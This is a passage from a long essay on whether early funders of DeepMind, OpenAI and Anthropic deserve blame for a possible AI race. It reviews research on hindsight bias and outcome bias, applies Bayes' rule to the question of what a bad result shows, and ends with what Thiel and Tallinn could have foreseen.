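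People who know how a decision turned out can make two different errors in judging it. Hindsight bias makes the result seem to have been more predictable than it was. Outcome bias means rating the decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result adds no relevant information about the decision. Suppose a funder backed a lab that later set off a race, and a well-informed person at the time would have put the chance of this at 5%. A critic who now thinks the chance was obviously 30% shows hindsight bias, while one who accepts the 5% but thinks worse of the decision because the race happened shows outcome bias. The same critic can make both errors, first judging the funder more negligent and more to blame because the race now seems to have been more likely than it was, then rating the decision lower still just because it ended badly.

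Hindsight bias is a problem even for people who accept moral luck. Moore thinks that causing harm makes someone more blameworthy, but that gives him no reason to think the harm changes what the odds were. A critic who rejects moral luck and sincerely tries to judge the funder by the odds at the time of the grant can still get those odds wrong, and a small error may be enough to reverse the verdict. Suppose a funder values a little extra safety at 1 and a dangerous race at −20. If the chance of a race is 4%, the expected value of her grant is 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16, so the grant is worth making. A critic who thinks the chance was 8% gets 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 20 = −0.68 and concludes that she should not have made it.

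### What seemed likely at the time

The classic experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, Fischhoff (2003) described giving 367 students in Israel short accounts of real events they were unlikely to know about. One account covered a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account and estimated how likely each of four results had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Others read the same account plus a sentence naming one of the four as the true result, though for most of these students that sentence was false.

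The English-speaking students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who had no result and 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled, which is about the size of the critic's error over the 4% grant. They rose most for results that had seemed unlikely, such as one possible ending to a near-riot in Atlanta, whose estimated chance went from 11% to 31%. Few people in 2010 expected DeepMind to get far, so if this pattern holds, its success is the kind of result that would distort judgement most.

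The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Someone reading a funder's old emails may likewise give more weight to a warning about a race than to an equally confident warning that came to nothing.

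Asking people to ignore the result barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Their estimates for the reported result were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. Another 94 students tried to guess how uninformed students had answered, and knowing the result raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Judging a funder ex ante also requires guessing what someone else could have expected.

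People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

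Some of the evidence about the early funders consists of similar memories, recalled after years rather than months. Tallinn was looking back two years when he said in 2023 that he had seen Anthropic as proliferation. If hindsight has affected his memory, he may have seen the danger less clearly than he now believes, and so may deserve less blame for running the risk. Funders also have a motive to remember their reasons as good. Documents written at the time of the gift, such as Open Philanthropy's explanation of its OpenAI grant, don't depend on memory, but the writers may have had other reasons to present the decision favourably.

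Hindsight bias is usually modest in size. Psychologists often measure it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, this means a typical person who knows the result gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. In an earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. They also found that the effect varied with how familiar people were with the task, and that general-knowledge questions could make it unusually large.

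Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), found a *d* of 0.60 in 890 people. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil with the version in which participants try to ignore the outcome. It found no significant difference, and a *d* of only 0.12 across all comparisons pooled. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, may not be independent of Seda and colleagues', since both projects also measured depressive symptoms and reported the finding in almost the same words.

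These failures are a reason to expect a small effect when the event is remote and the reader has no stake in it, but they do not outweigh the two large reviews. However, only 12 of the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues combined were unpublished. If researchers often leave null results unpublished, the true average is probably somewhat lower than 0.39.

### The same decision with a different result

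To test for outcome bias alone, researchers have to keep the odds fixed and change only the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) did this with 20 students and 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pains that stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in another.

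The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the doctor 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. They rated the rest equally, sometimes because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether results ought to count, and seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

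Perhaps the students suspected that the doctor knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with money and a fair roulette wheel, so that the man choosing could not know more about the odds than the participants did. He could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. What he had missed also affected their ratings of the safe choice, which they gave 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People who turned DeepMind down in 2010 could therefore face outcome bias too, since they may look foolish to someone thinking of the money they missed but wise to someone thinking of the AI race.

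Baron and Hershey also varied how certain the odds were. In some cases, one hospital study put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to prefer either. For the heart operation, success raised the rating by 2.8 points on the 60-point scale when the risk was disputed and by 3.0 points when it was a definite 8%. With only 29 participants, this comparison cannot detect small differences, but it suggests that people judge by results whether the odds are known or disputed.

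A much larger replication found a stronger effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On the same scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision at 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and at 0.68 when it failed. The effect size (*d*) was 1.10 when the doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as the only replication of Baron and Hershey's paper, and as a success.

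Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said the result *should* count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said that results should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher (*d* = 0.64). The majority were not breaking a rule of their own, so it takes an argument to show that they were wrong. Some of them may also have misunderstood the question and said yes because a doctor should consider the *possible* outcomes of an operation.

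### From likelihood to blame

Baron and Hershey thought that a result could affect people's view of a decision either directly or by changing how likely they thought the result had been. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch compared this idea with the possibility that outcome bias and hindsight bias work separately. They asked people to look back on the 2012 London Olympics and found that people's views of the Games' success and of its foreseeability had independent effects.

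When people judge blame for harm, though, perceived likelihood seems to explain much of the outcome's effect. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski compared people who considered a flood precaution in advance with people who judged it after a flood. They found that how likely people thought the flood had been, looking back, affected how culpable they thought the decision-maker was. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, traced the steps between knowing the outcome and assigning blame in ten experiments with 2,043 people.

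Their main story was about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her fruit pickers beside a river. She has paid for flood protection since the river flooded two years ago, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

In the first experiment, 169 people read one ending each. Those who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely (*d* = 0.66) and that Ms Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year (0.78). They were more inclined to say that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, the test of negligence (0.61). They also blamed her more (0.70) and thought she deserved more punishment (1.18). In Kneer and Skoczeń's analysis of these answers, the deaths made her confidence seem less reasonable,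 which made her seem more negligent and so more blameworthy. After they allowed for those steps, the ending had no significant direct effect on blame, but about two-thirds of its effect on punishment was direct.

This weakens Moore's argument, which takes people's greater resentment of those who cause harm as evidence that the harm itself makes them more blameworthy. If much of the extra blame comes from misjudging how big the risk was, the resentment is poor evidence for that conclusion.

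Kneer and Machery similarly found that people who compare the two drivers mostly blame them equally. Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the comparison with 84 people, who read about two farmers whose stories ended differently. More than 60% blamed the farmers equally, and about 80% rated the likelihood of the floods in the two cases within five points of each other out of 100. Only 49% thought the farmers deserved equal punishment. In a second story, a man tests a newly repaired car by speeding through an intersection, and either meets no one or injures another driver. 86% of people gave both versions of the man the same blame, but only 48% gave them the same punishment.

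Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that extra blame in single cases is an error by people's own standards, and that moral luck is not much of a philosophical puzzle. Their case is strong for likelihood, since hardly anyone who sees the two farmers together thinks one flood was much likelier than the other. It is weaker for blame, because about a quarter of people still blamed the unlucky person more, and seeing two nearly identical stories may lead people to give identical answers whether or not they have thought about it. Even a large majority would not settle whether Moore or Zimmerman is right.

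Perceived negligence also explains most of the extra blame in *They Should Have Known Better*, in which Nobes and Martin (2021) gave versions of a story to 343 people. In the story, a woman drives through a large pile of leaves because her little brother asks her to. She doesn't know that the pile hides either some sticks or two children, who die. Some versions described her as careful, negligent or reckless, and others did not mention how careful she was.

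The children's deaths added 5.4 points to the punishment people chose for the driver on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.9 points to blame. Nearly all of the increase in blame came from people thinking she had been more negligent. Severe punishment usually required both fault and harm. When the driver was negligent or reckless and the children died, 80% of people would have jailed her for at least a few weeks, compared with 34% when she was careful and they died, and 5% when she was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks.

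Nobes and Martin also found that people who knew nothing about the driver's level of care thought her about as blameworthy as did people who knew she had been negligent. Without that information, they assumed she had been careless. The early funders left a patchy record of what they considered before they gave money. A reader who finds no sign that a funder weighed the risks may assume that he ignored them, when he may just not have written his reasons down.

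These findings do not fully establish whether people judge negligence first or want to blame first. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues think that people see a bad result, want to blame someone, and only then decide that the person was negligent. Both accounts predict that blame and perceived negligence will rise together. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) used a story from Alicke's research, in which a man shoots a suspected intruder who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. In Alicke's study, people rated the man's blame at 3.6 out of 10 if he had killed a burglar and 5.8 if he had killed the friend.

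Nobes and colleagues tested 300 people and found that the victim's identity had only a slight effect, while perceived negligence strongly affected blame, punishment and judgements of wrongness. A second experiment with 241 people used a bigger contrast, in which the suspected intruder was either harmed or unharmed, and this outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment. The researchers suggest that people may be sensibly updating their view of how careless the man they were judging had been, rather than making a mistake. An earlier review they cite found only weak correlations between the severity of an outcome and blame (0.17) or responsibility (0.08).

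### Ways to reduce the effect

In his review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce the bias. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies more active than warnings, using both the flood and car stories. The table shows how much the bad ending still affected people's answers in the flood story, measured by *d*.

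| What people did or learned | Participants | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending, with no remedy | 169 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Compared both endings side by side | 84 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the ending | 175 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read two possible endings, then learned which was real | 321, including a group without the remedy | 0.48 | 0.44 |
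| Learned that an expert put the risk at 5% | 169 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk in advance was the least effective remedy. People who had written down a figure before learning the outcome still changed their view of the risk afterwards. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the results from both stories, this remedy did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on judgements of negligence or blame. In the car story, the effect on blame was slightly larger with the remedy (0.68) than without it (0.52).

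Showing people an alternative ending worked better. The bad ending no longer had a significant effect on perceived likelihood or negligence in either story. Its effect on blame was no longer significant in the car story, and in the flood experiment it fell to 0.48, from 0.94 in a comparison group that read only one ending. The remedy takes very little effort, because people only have to keep in mind a second way things could have gone.

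Expert testimony was the most effective way to correct people's estimates of the odds. In this version, Ms Russel's case went to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5%. After that, people who knew about the deaths no longer thought that a flood had been significantly likelier, or Ms Russel significantly more negligent, than people who read about the dry year did. This also counts against Alicke's account, because an expert's figure should not have made so much difference if people decided to blame her first and found the negligence afterwards. But a small gap in blame and a larger one in punishment remained, which suggests that some of the effect comes directly from the result. Even after reading the expert's figure, over half of the participants put the objective risk above 5%.

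### Professional judges

Courts often have to decide whether someone should have foreseen a harm that has already happened. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, earlier studies of judges were few and had mixed results. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan therefore gave a criminal case to 84 German judges and told half of them the outcome. The judges who knew the outcome thought the harm had been more foreseeable, which made them more likely to find negligence.

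These judges were fairly new to the job, with an average age of 31 and between one and eight years of trial experience, so older judges might do better. They showed the bias only when asked about the specific harm in the case. When Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked whether *some* harm had been foreseeable, knowing the outcome made no significant difference. That may be because judges who knew the outcome had it in mind, while the others had to guess what sort of harm the question meant. The distinction between specific and general harm could matter for the funders, several of whom clearly foresaw that AI might be dangerous in some way. Hindsight is more likely to exaggerate how clearly anyone could have foreseen the particular danger of a race between labs that safety-minded people had helped to start.

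Oeberst and Goeckenjan add that hindsight bias comes from people's effort to explain what happened, not from lazy thinking. People look for causes, find them, and give little weight to facts that pointed the other way. They show less bias when they lack the time or attention to do this. So a critic cannot escape the bias just by studying the history of AI labs in more depth. A detailed account of how DeepMind led to OpenAI, and OpenAI to Anthropic, may make the race seem even more inevitable. A critic can reduce the bias by working out how the same facts could have led somewhere else, much as Kneer and Skoczeń's participants did when they read a second ending.

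### Applying this to the funders

None of these experiments asked people to judge someone who had funded an AI lab. The closest is probably a 2021 investment study by König-Kersting and colleagues, which Aiyer and colleagues cite. It found that people's trust in financial agents depended on the outcomes of risky investments, even though those outcomes were random. That is close to judging an investor's skill, but not to blaming her for endangering the public.

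The same biases probably affect judgements of the funders, because they have appeared in judgements of wars, operations, floods and car accidents. Their size is much harder to predict. Participants in these studies usually spent a few minutes on a short story about a stranger and learned exactly how it ended. People who judge Musk or Moskovitz may have followed them for years, and may like or dislike them for reasons unrelated to AI. The outcome is also less clear, because the labs have made fortunes and useful products, while much of the harm people fear from a race lies in the future. People may overrate the funders' judgement if they think mainly of the money, or underrate it if they think mainly of the race.

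The biggest difference is that nobody knows the odds the funders faced. A bypass patient's 8% chance of dying can be estimated from earlier operations, but there was no such record for start-ups trying to build general intelligence. Fischhoff pointed out that one-off events have no agreed probability. Nobody can disprove a claim that there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Because he had assigned people to groups at random, he could show that knowing a result raised their estimates of its probability on average, but not which estimates were correct.

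Hindsight bias gives a funder only a partial defence. It is a reason for critics to lower their estimates of how foreseeable the race was, but it does not establish by how much, or that the race was unforeseeable. A critic who warned about the race in 2015 was not relying on hindsight, and even one who first thought of it in 2025 may still be right. Judging whether the race was foreseeable takes evidence from before the result, such as what experts expected at the time and which warnings a funder had heard.

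Without agreed odds, expert testimony isn't a simple remedy either. No expert can testify that there was a 5% chance in 2017 that OpenAI would start a race, and Kneer and Skoczeń warn that such figures sway people so much that courts should choose their experts with care. An invented number could replace one bias with another. For medical cases, Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving the expert only the information the doctor had at the time. But they admit that this fails when a case is famous, and almost anyone qualified to assess an early investment in DeepMind already knows what happened to it.

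Other endings are easier to imagine because several nearly happened. DeepMind almost missed payroll when Founders Fund broke its promise, and OpenAI was short of money after Musk suspended his gifts. If either had closed, its backers would probably now look like the backers of Vicarious, whom hardly anyone blames. Comparing Vicarious's backers with theirs is something like comparing the two farmers, although the investors were not choosing in identical circumstances. A critic can ask whether she would call the decision to fund DeepMind careless if DeepMind had ended up selling robot software to Google. If she would not, she needs to point to something the investors knew or could have found out in 2010, rather than to later events.

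## When is a bad outcome evidence of a bad decision?

Bad results can be evidence of a bad decision, even for a critic who worries about hindsight bias, because careless decisions usually turn out badly more often than careful ones. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, people can reasonably suspect carelessness without having watched the operation. Results are most useful when nobody can see the reasoning behind a decision, and the early funders left only patchy records of theirs. Even Baron and Hershey, who ran the best-known experiments on outcome bias, accepted that judging a decision by its outcome can be appropriate when there is little other information.

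Someone who judges decisions only ex ante, and who rejects moral luck completely, can still use results as evidence. Lawyers have argued about such evidence for decades. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) describes a 1988 case in which a police officer had shot a driver who, he said, had reached into his coat. The driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not learn this, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it would help the jury decide whether the driver had really moved as the officer described. Both groups wanted to judge the officer by the situation he faced at the time, but they disagreed about whether a later discovery could help establish what that situation was.

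People may give too much weight to a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision. In *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, Pelled (2023) describes a legal debate between those who think hindsight bias distorts verdicts and those who think jurors are right to revise their view of a defendant once they know what happened.

### Can hindsight bias be rational?

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is good reasoning. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), he imagines a juror who must judge how likely a train derailment was, given what the railway company knew beforehand. She gives a higher figure if she knows that a train did derail, and Hedden offers two independent reasons why she may be right.

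Someone judging a railway company after a derailment doesn't have all the company's evidence. People who have worked on a railway for years notice things that no briefing can fully convey. Because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment makes it more likely that the staff had seen signs of danger. Similarly, if a dangerous race between AI labs has begun, it is somewhat more likely that people close to the labs had reason to expect one.

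The other reason applies even if she has all the evidence, because she may have misread it. Hedden imagines an analyst with data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember which of two formulas to use. One gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. He then learns that an exposed person did get the cancer. By the rules of probability, he should now be 99.9% confident that the first formula is the right way to read the data he already had.

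How far an estimate should rise after the event depends on how unsure the person was, so a large rise can be reasonable for someone who didn't know the odds even though it would be a gross error for someone who did. Suppose a critic wonders what probability a well-informed observer in 2015 would have given to a race. She thinks the answer was either 4% or 6%, with equal probability, so her average is 5%. If such observers' estimates are generally accurate, learning that the race happened should raise her average only to 5.2%. Now suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer was 1% and a 20% chance that it was 30%. Her average is 6.8%. A race is 30 times as likely if the higher figure is right, so when one happens her confidence in that figure should rise from 20% to 88%, and her average to about 27%.

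Hedden accepts that people can revise their estimates too far, or revise them for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. But he warns that attempts to remove hindsight bias, such as asking jurors to imagine the opposite result, could make people's estimates less accurate. His argument also changes how we should read Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, in which most of the reported results were false but the students had no reason to doubt them. Someone who trusts a false report can reason well and still end up with a worse estimate, so the students' higher estimates do not by themselves prove that they reasoned badly.

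Another philosopher, Kevin Dorst, applies similar reasoning to people's memories of their own opinions. His blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that someone who trusts her own judgement but is unsure what she used to think should lean towards thinking she expected whatever happened. A commenter objected that a later event cannot change the probability someone gave earlier. Dorst answered that it changes only the person's best guess about that probability, and that the new guess will be too high only if her first guess was accurate.

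Dorst's argument justifies some revision, but people seem to revise too much. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people tended to remember their Nixon forecasts as closer to what they thought had happened than the forecasts really were. If people had allowed for the outcome by the right amount, their overestimates and underestimates would have roughly cancelled out.

Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, sets out Hedden's main insights as two principles and replies that psychologists often recognise them already, using them to explain findings and design studies. Gerken concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment, for example, avoids Hedden's objection because the gambler's loss gave participants no new information about the odds but still lowered their ratings of the decision. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports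 that people rated a successful heart operation with an 8% risk of death (1.66 on a scale from −3 to 3) above one with a 2% risk in which the patient died (0.88).

Kneer and Skoczeń also called the effect of outcomes a bias rather than a reasonable inference, because most people who saw the two strawberry farmers side by side thought the floods had been about equally likely. This does not refute Hedden. Someone who compares two identical farms knows that they faced the same risk and should give both the same probability of flooding, but someone who hears only about the flooded farm has different evidence and may be right to give a higher one.

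Their experiment with an expert witness is more informative. If people use a flood to judge how big the risk was, they should rely on a better source of information when they have one. The expert's figure largely removed the flood's effect on judgments of likelihood and negligence, but a small gap in blame remained. Hedden's argument cannot easily justify that gap, because the flood should have added almost nothing to what the expert had told them.

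*Finding Error* (Sanchirico 2003) argued that lawyers were confusing hindsight bias with the rational use of outcomes to judge what other people had believed. The experiments suggest that both occur, often in the same person. Someone who raises her estimate after a bad result may be right to raise it but wrong about how much.

### How much a bad result shows

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a critic is 70% confident (an invented figure) that a funder decided carefully, and then the funder's lab does serious harm. How much her confidence should fall depends on how often harm follows careful decisions compared with careless ones.

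Suppose that harm follows 40% of careful decisions and 60% of careless ones. Out of 1,000 such funders, 700 are careful and 280 of them meet with harm, while 300 are careless and 180 of them do. So 280 of the 460 funders whose labs do harm were careful:

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%

The critic should still think that the funder was probably careful. But if harm follows only 5% of careful decisions and 50% of careless ones, her confidence should collapse:

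(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.035 / 0.185 ≈ 19%

The table adds a case in which harm is rare whether or not the funder is careful. The critic starts at 70% in every row.

| Harm after careful decisions | Harm after careless decisions | Confidence in the funder's care if harm follows | Confidence if no harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 61% | 78% |
| 5% | 50% | 19% | 82% |
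| 5% | 6% | 66% | 70% |

A bad outcome is strong evidence of carelessness only when it would have been rare among careful people and much more common among careless ones. The last row shows that rarity alone is not enough. The right-hand column also explains why Vicarious's backers deserve only a little credit for Vicarious not causing harm, since many careless investors would have got the same result.

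A less severe outcome can be stronger evidence of a bad decision. Wittlin compares a sponge left inside a patient with a fatal heart attack after an operation. The heart attack is worse for the patient, but it can follow good surgery, whereas careful teams hardly ever leave a sponge behind. A race between labs looks more like the heart attack because it depends largely on what rivals do. A funder who asked every sensible question might still have backed a lab that ended up in a race. A lab that accepted money for safety research and never hired anyone to do it would be more like the sponge, because a funder who checked on the lab would probably have noticed.

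The size of a loss can be evidence of a bad decision when care limits how bad things can get. Wittlin imagines three advisers whose clients asked for safe investments. One investment loses 2% of its value, another 40% and the last 99%. A competent adviser could easily lose 2%, but a loss of 99% suggests gross negligence or even fraud. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because the harm from an AI race depends mainly on how powerful the technology becomes, and careful and careless funders of the same lab would be involved in the same harm.

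People can agree about all of this and still disagree about a funder, because they began with different levels of confidence in that funder. Wittlin gives an example in which bad outcomes follow 75% of bad decisions and 25% of good ones. After a bad outcome, a critic who had been 50% confident that a funder had decided well would drop to 25%, but an admirer who had been 95% confident would drop only to 86%. Both would have responded correctly to the result. To settle their disagreement, they would have to discuss why their initial confidence differed so much.

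A critic can also easily count a result twice. Wittlin notes that every negligence case involves an injury, and that drivers who hit another car while changing lanes are much more likely to have been negligent than drivers who change lanes in general. People discuss the early funders because their labs became important, so the funders have been selected in a similar way. If a critic's estimate of 70% already reflects her belief that the labs are in a dangerous race, she should not lower it again because of that race. She needs to start from what she would have thought of the funder before she knew about the race.

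We can learn from a result how large a risk was, but not how much risk was acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who takes half of his children's savings to a casino and bets it all on black. He has a 52.6% chance of losing, and the result doesn't change how prudent the bet was. Similarly, if everyone agreed that a grant had carried a 5% chance of starting a race, the fact that a race started could not show that 5% was too high. To judge that, people would have to compare the danger with the good the grant might have done.

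### What weakens the inference

Direct evidence of a funder's reasoning usually makes the outcome less important as evidence. Wittlin points out that a witness who saw a red car run a stop sign is valuable until a video turns up. Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to OpenAI in writing, so people who dispute the grant can examine its reasons. They may still learn something from the outcome, because Hedden's argument about misread evidence also applies to written reasons. But they have less need to guess whether Open Philanthropy considered the risks at all.

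When no record of a decision is public, treating a bad outcome as provisional evidence of a bad decision may encourage funders to produce one. Courts once treated bad outcomes this way when the defendant had information that the injured person could not get. If a barrel fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the warehouse owner had to explain how it could have happened without negligence. Funders similarly hold any emails and memos that would show what they considered. Their silence counts against them only if a careful funder would probably have kept such records. That is a fair assumption about a large foundation, but less fair about someone who invested his own money after a few conversations.

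A single result is also weak evidence because good and bad luck can't average out over one case. Suppose a funder backed three labs and all three did harm, with the same 40% and 60% chances as in the first example. If the results were independent, applying Bayes' rule three times would lower the critic's confidence that the funder was careful from 70% to 41%. Ten independent harms would lower it to about 4%, since that many would be hard to explain as bad luck.

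The results of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent. OpenAI and Anthropic both began partly as reactions to an earlier lab, and all three have had to respond to their rivals' releases. If harm comes from the race between them, it is one event with several participants. In the extreme case, where any lab that joins the race is bound to share in the harm, learning that the second and third labs shared in it adds no evidence, and the critic's confidence should stay at 61% however many of the three labs the funder backed.

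Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic. If both did harm, confidence that he decided carefully would be between 51% and 61% under the same invented figures, depending on how closely the two results were linked. But he made the two decisions about a decade apart and knew far more when he made the second. A critic can assess each decision on the evidence he had at the time, even if she can't count the race as two separate failures.

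Good results can share a cause as well. Someone who got rich from both DeepMind and Anthropic may have made one correct prediction, that AI would become valuable, and profited from it twice. Opinions about the funders can also share a cause. MIT's *Using reason, again and again* cites Hedden's 2017 suggestion that juries should perhaps not deliberate, partly because discussion "destroys the independence of jurors' judgments". Ten commentators who condemn a funder after reading one another's essays provide much less evidence than ten who reached the same view separately.

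### Trust and blame

Even good evidence that a funder made a mistake does not show that she deserves blame. Wittlin explains that a bad outcome can count against someone's assessment of a risk only if the outcome suggests that the assessment was wrong, and its being wrong suggests that it was unreasonable. A funder might have studied a lab for months, asked the best experts she could find about the danger of a race, and accepted their view that it was remote. If a race followed, that would suggest that she and the experts were wrong, but it would hardly suggest that she was careless.

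A donor hiring someone to run a new AI safety fund could still reasonably pass over an early funder who made an honest mistake, without accusing her of anything. The job requires predicting how labs and their rivals will behave, and her mistake is evidence of how well she can do that. Because the donor has to choose somebody, a small loss of confidence in her may be enough to make another candidate the better choice.

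Blaming a funder requires stronger evidence than distrusting her, because blame wrongs her if she was careful. A critic who is 61% confident that a funder was careful should not call her careless. Nor should the critic assign her 39% of the blame, since the funder either was careless or wasn't. If the critic's confidence is only 19%, she has much better grounds for suspicion, but if she blamed every such funder, she would still be wrong about nearly one in five. She can reasonably refuse to trust the funder with more money while she looks for evidence of what the funder did.

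An investor can even earn more trust as a forecaster while deserving more blame. Suppose he predicts that a lab will start a dangerous race, backs it anyway because he expects to get rich, and is right about both. His success is a good reason to take his next forecast seriously. But he is also more blameworthy than an investor who didn't foresee the race, because he knowingly put other people in danger for money. Richards thinks that results matter as evidence of character, but in this case the investor's expectation of the race already reveals his character, and the race itself would add little.

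Trust in a funder should also be specific to what its record shows. Founders Fund's early stake in DeepMind is some evidence that the firm could recognise a valuable company before others did, but almost none that it could predict or prevent a race. A donor who wants AI to be safer should care more about how well a funder's ideas for making it safer have worked. Hedden makes a related point about rival theories of what evidence supports, saying that "track record matters". Several early funders relied on the idea that a lab run by people who worried about AI would make the field safer. If such labs mostly end up racing, future donors should have less confidence in that idea, even if it was reasonable when the early funders acted on it.

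## What could funders foresee in 2010, 2015 and 2021?

A harm was foreseeable if a reasonably careful person in the funder's position would have seen a serious chance of it. This standard requires more than imagining the harm, which anyone can do with a new technology, but less than certainty, which nobody can have. A man who parks on a steep hill with the handbrake off should expect that his car might roll into someone. If he parks on level ground with the brake on, a lorry could still push the car into a pedestrian, but he need not have thought of that.

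The standard is stricter for people with special knowledge. An investor who had spent a year reading about the dangers of AI had less excuse for overlooking them than one who had never heard of them, though even the uninformed investor could have asked a few questions. The worse the possible harm, the smaller the chance that counts as serious. A 1% chance of poisoning guests deserves attention, unlike a 1% chance of spilling their tea.

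The charge against the early funders also requires that they could have foreseen that their labs would help start a race, not just that AI might be dangerous. Evidence from before the outcome was known is scarce for 2010 and more plentiful for later years.

### DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference Thiel funded for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine 1843 (2019), says Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation so that he could have one minute with Thiel. According to an online *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Shane Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder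 Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) says Hassabis then won Thiel's interest at a party at Thiel's house by talking about chess, specifically the different strengths of the bishop and the knight.

So DeepMind's first big investor met its founders through one of the best-known people warning about what they wanted to build. Thiel had certainly heard the warning. At the 2009 Summit, the year before he invested, he said that his biggest fear was not a robot uprising. He worried that the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake people, would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He also took Yudkowsky's side of the argument seriously enough to support it. By 2018 his foundation had given $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape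 our control and destroy us?*

Thiel therefore knew of the general danger and had weighed it against stagnation. He may have been wrong to rank stagnation as the greater danger. We can't tell from his talk whether he expected DeepMind to attract rivals.

Jaan Tallinn knew more about the risks of AI. In 2007 he came across one of Yudkowsky's essays and spent most of a year reading the rest. He then emailed Yudkowsky to agree that preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in 2009 and talked for four hours. Tallinn got to know Hassabis in about 2011, so he already believed that the technology could wipe people out when he invested in DeepMind. The email is rare evidence from before the investment, and it rules out any claim that he had not thought about the danger.

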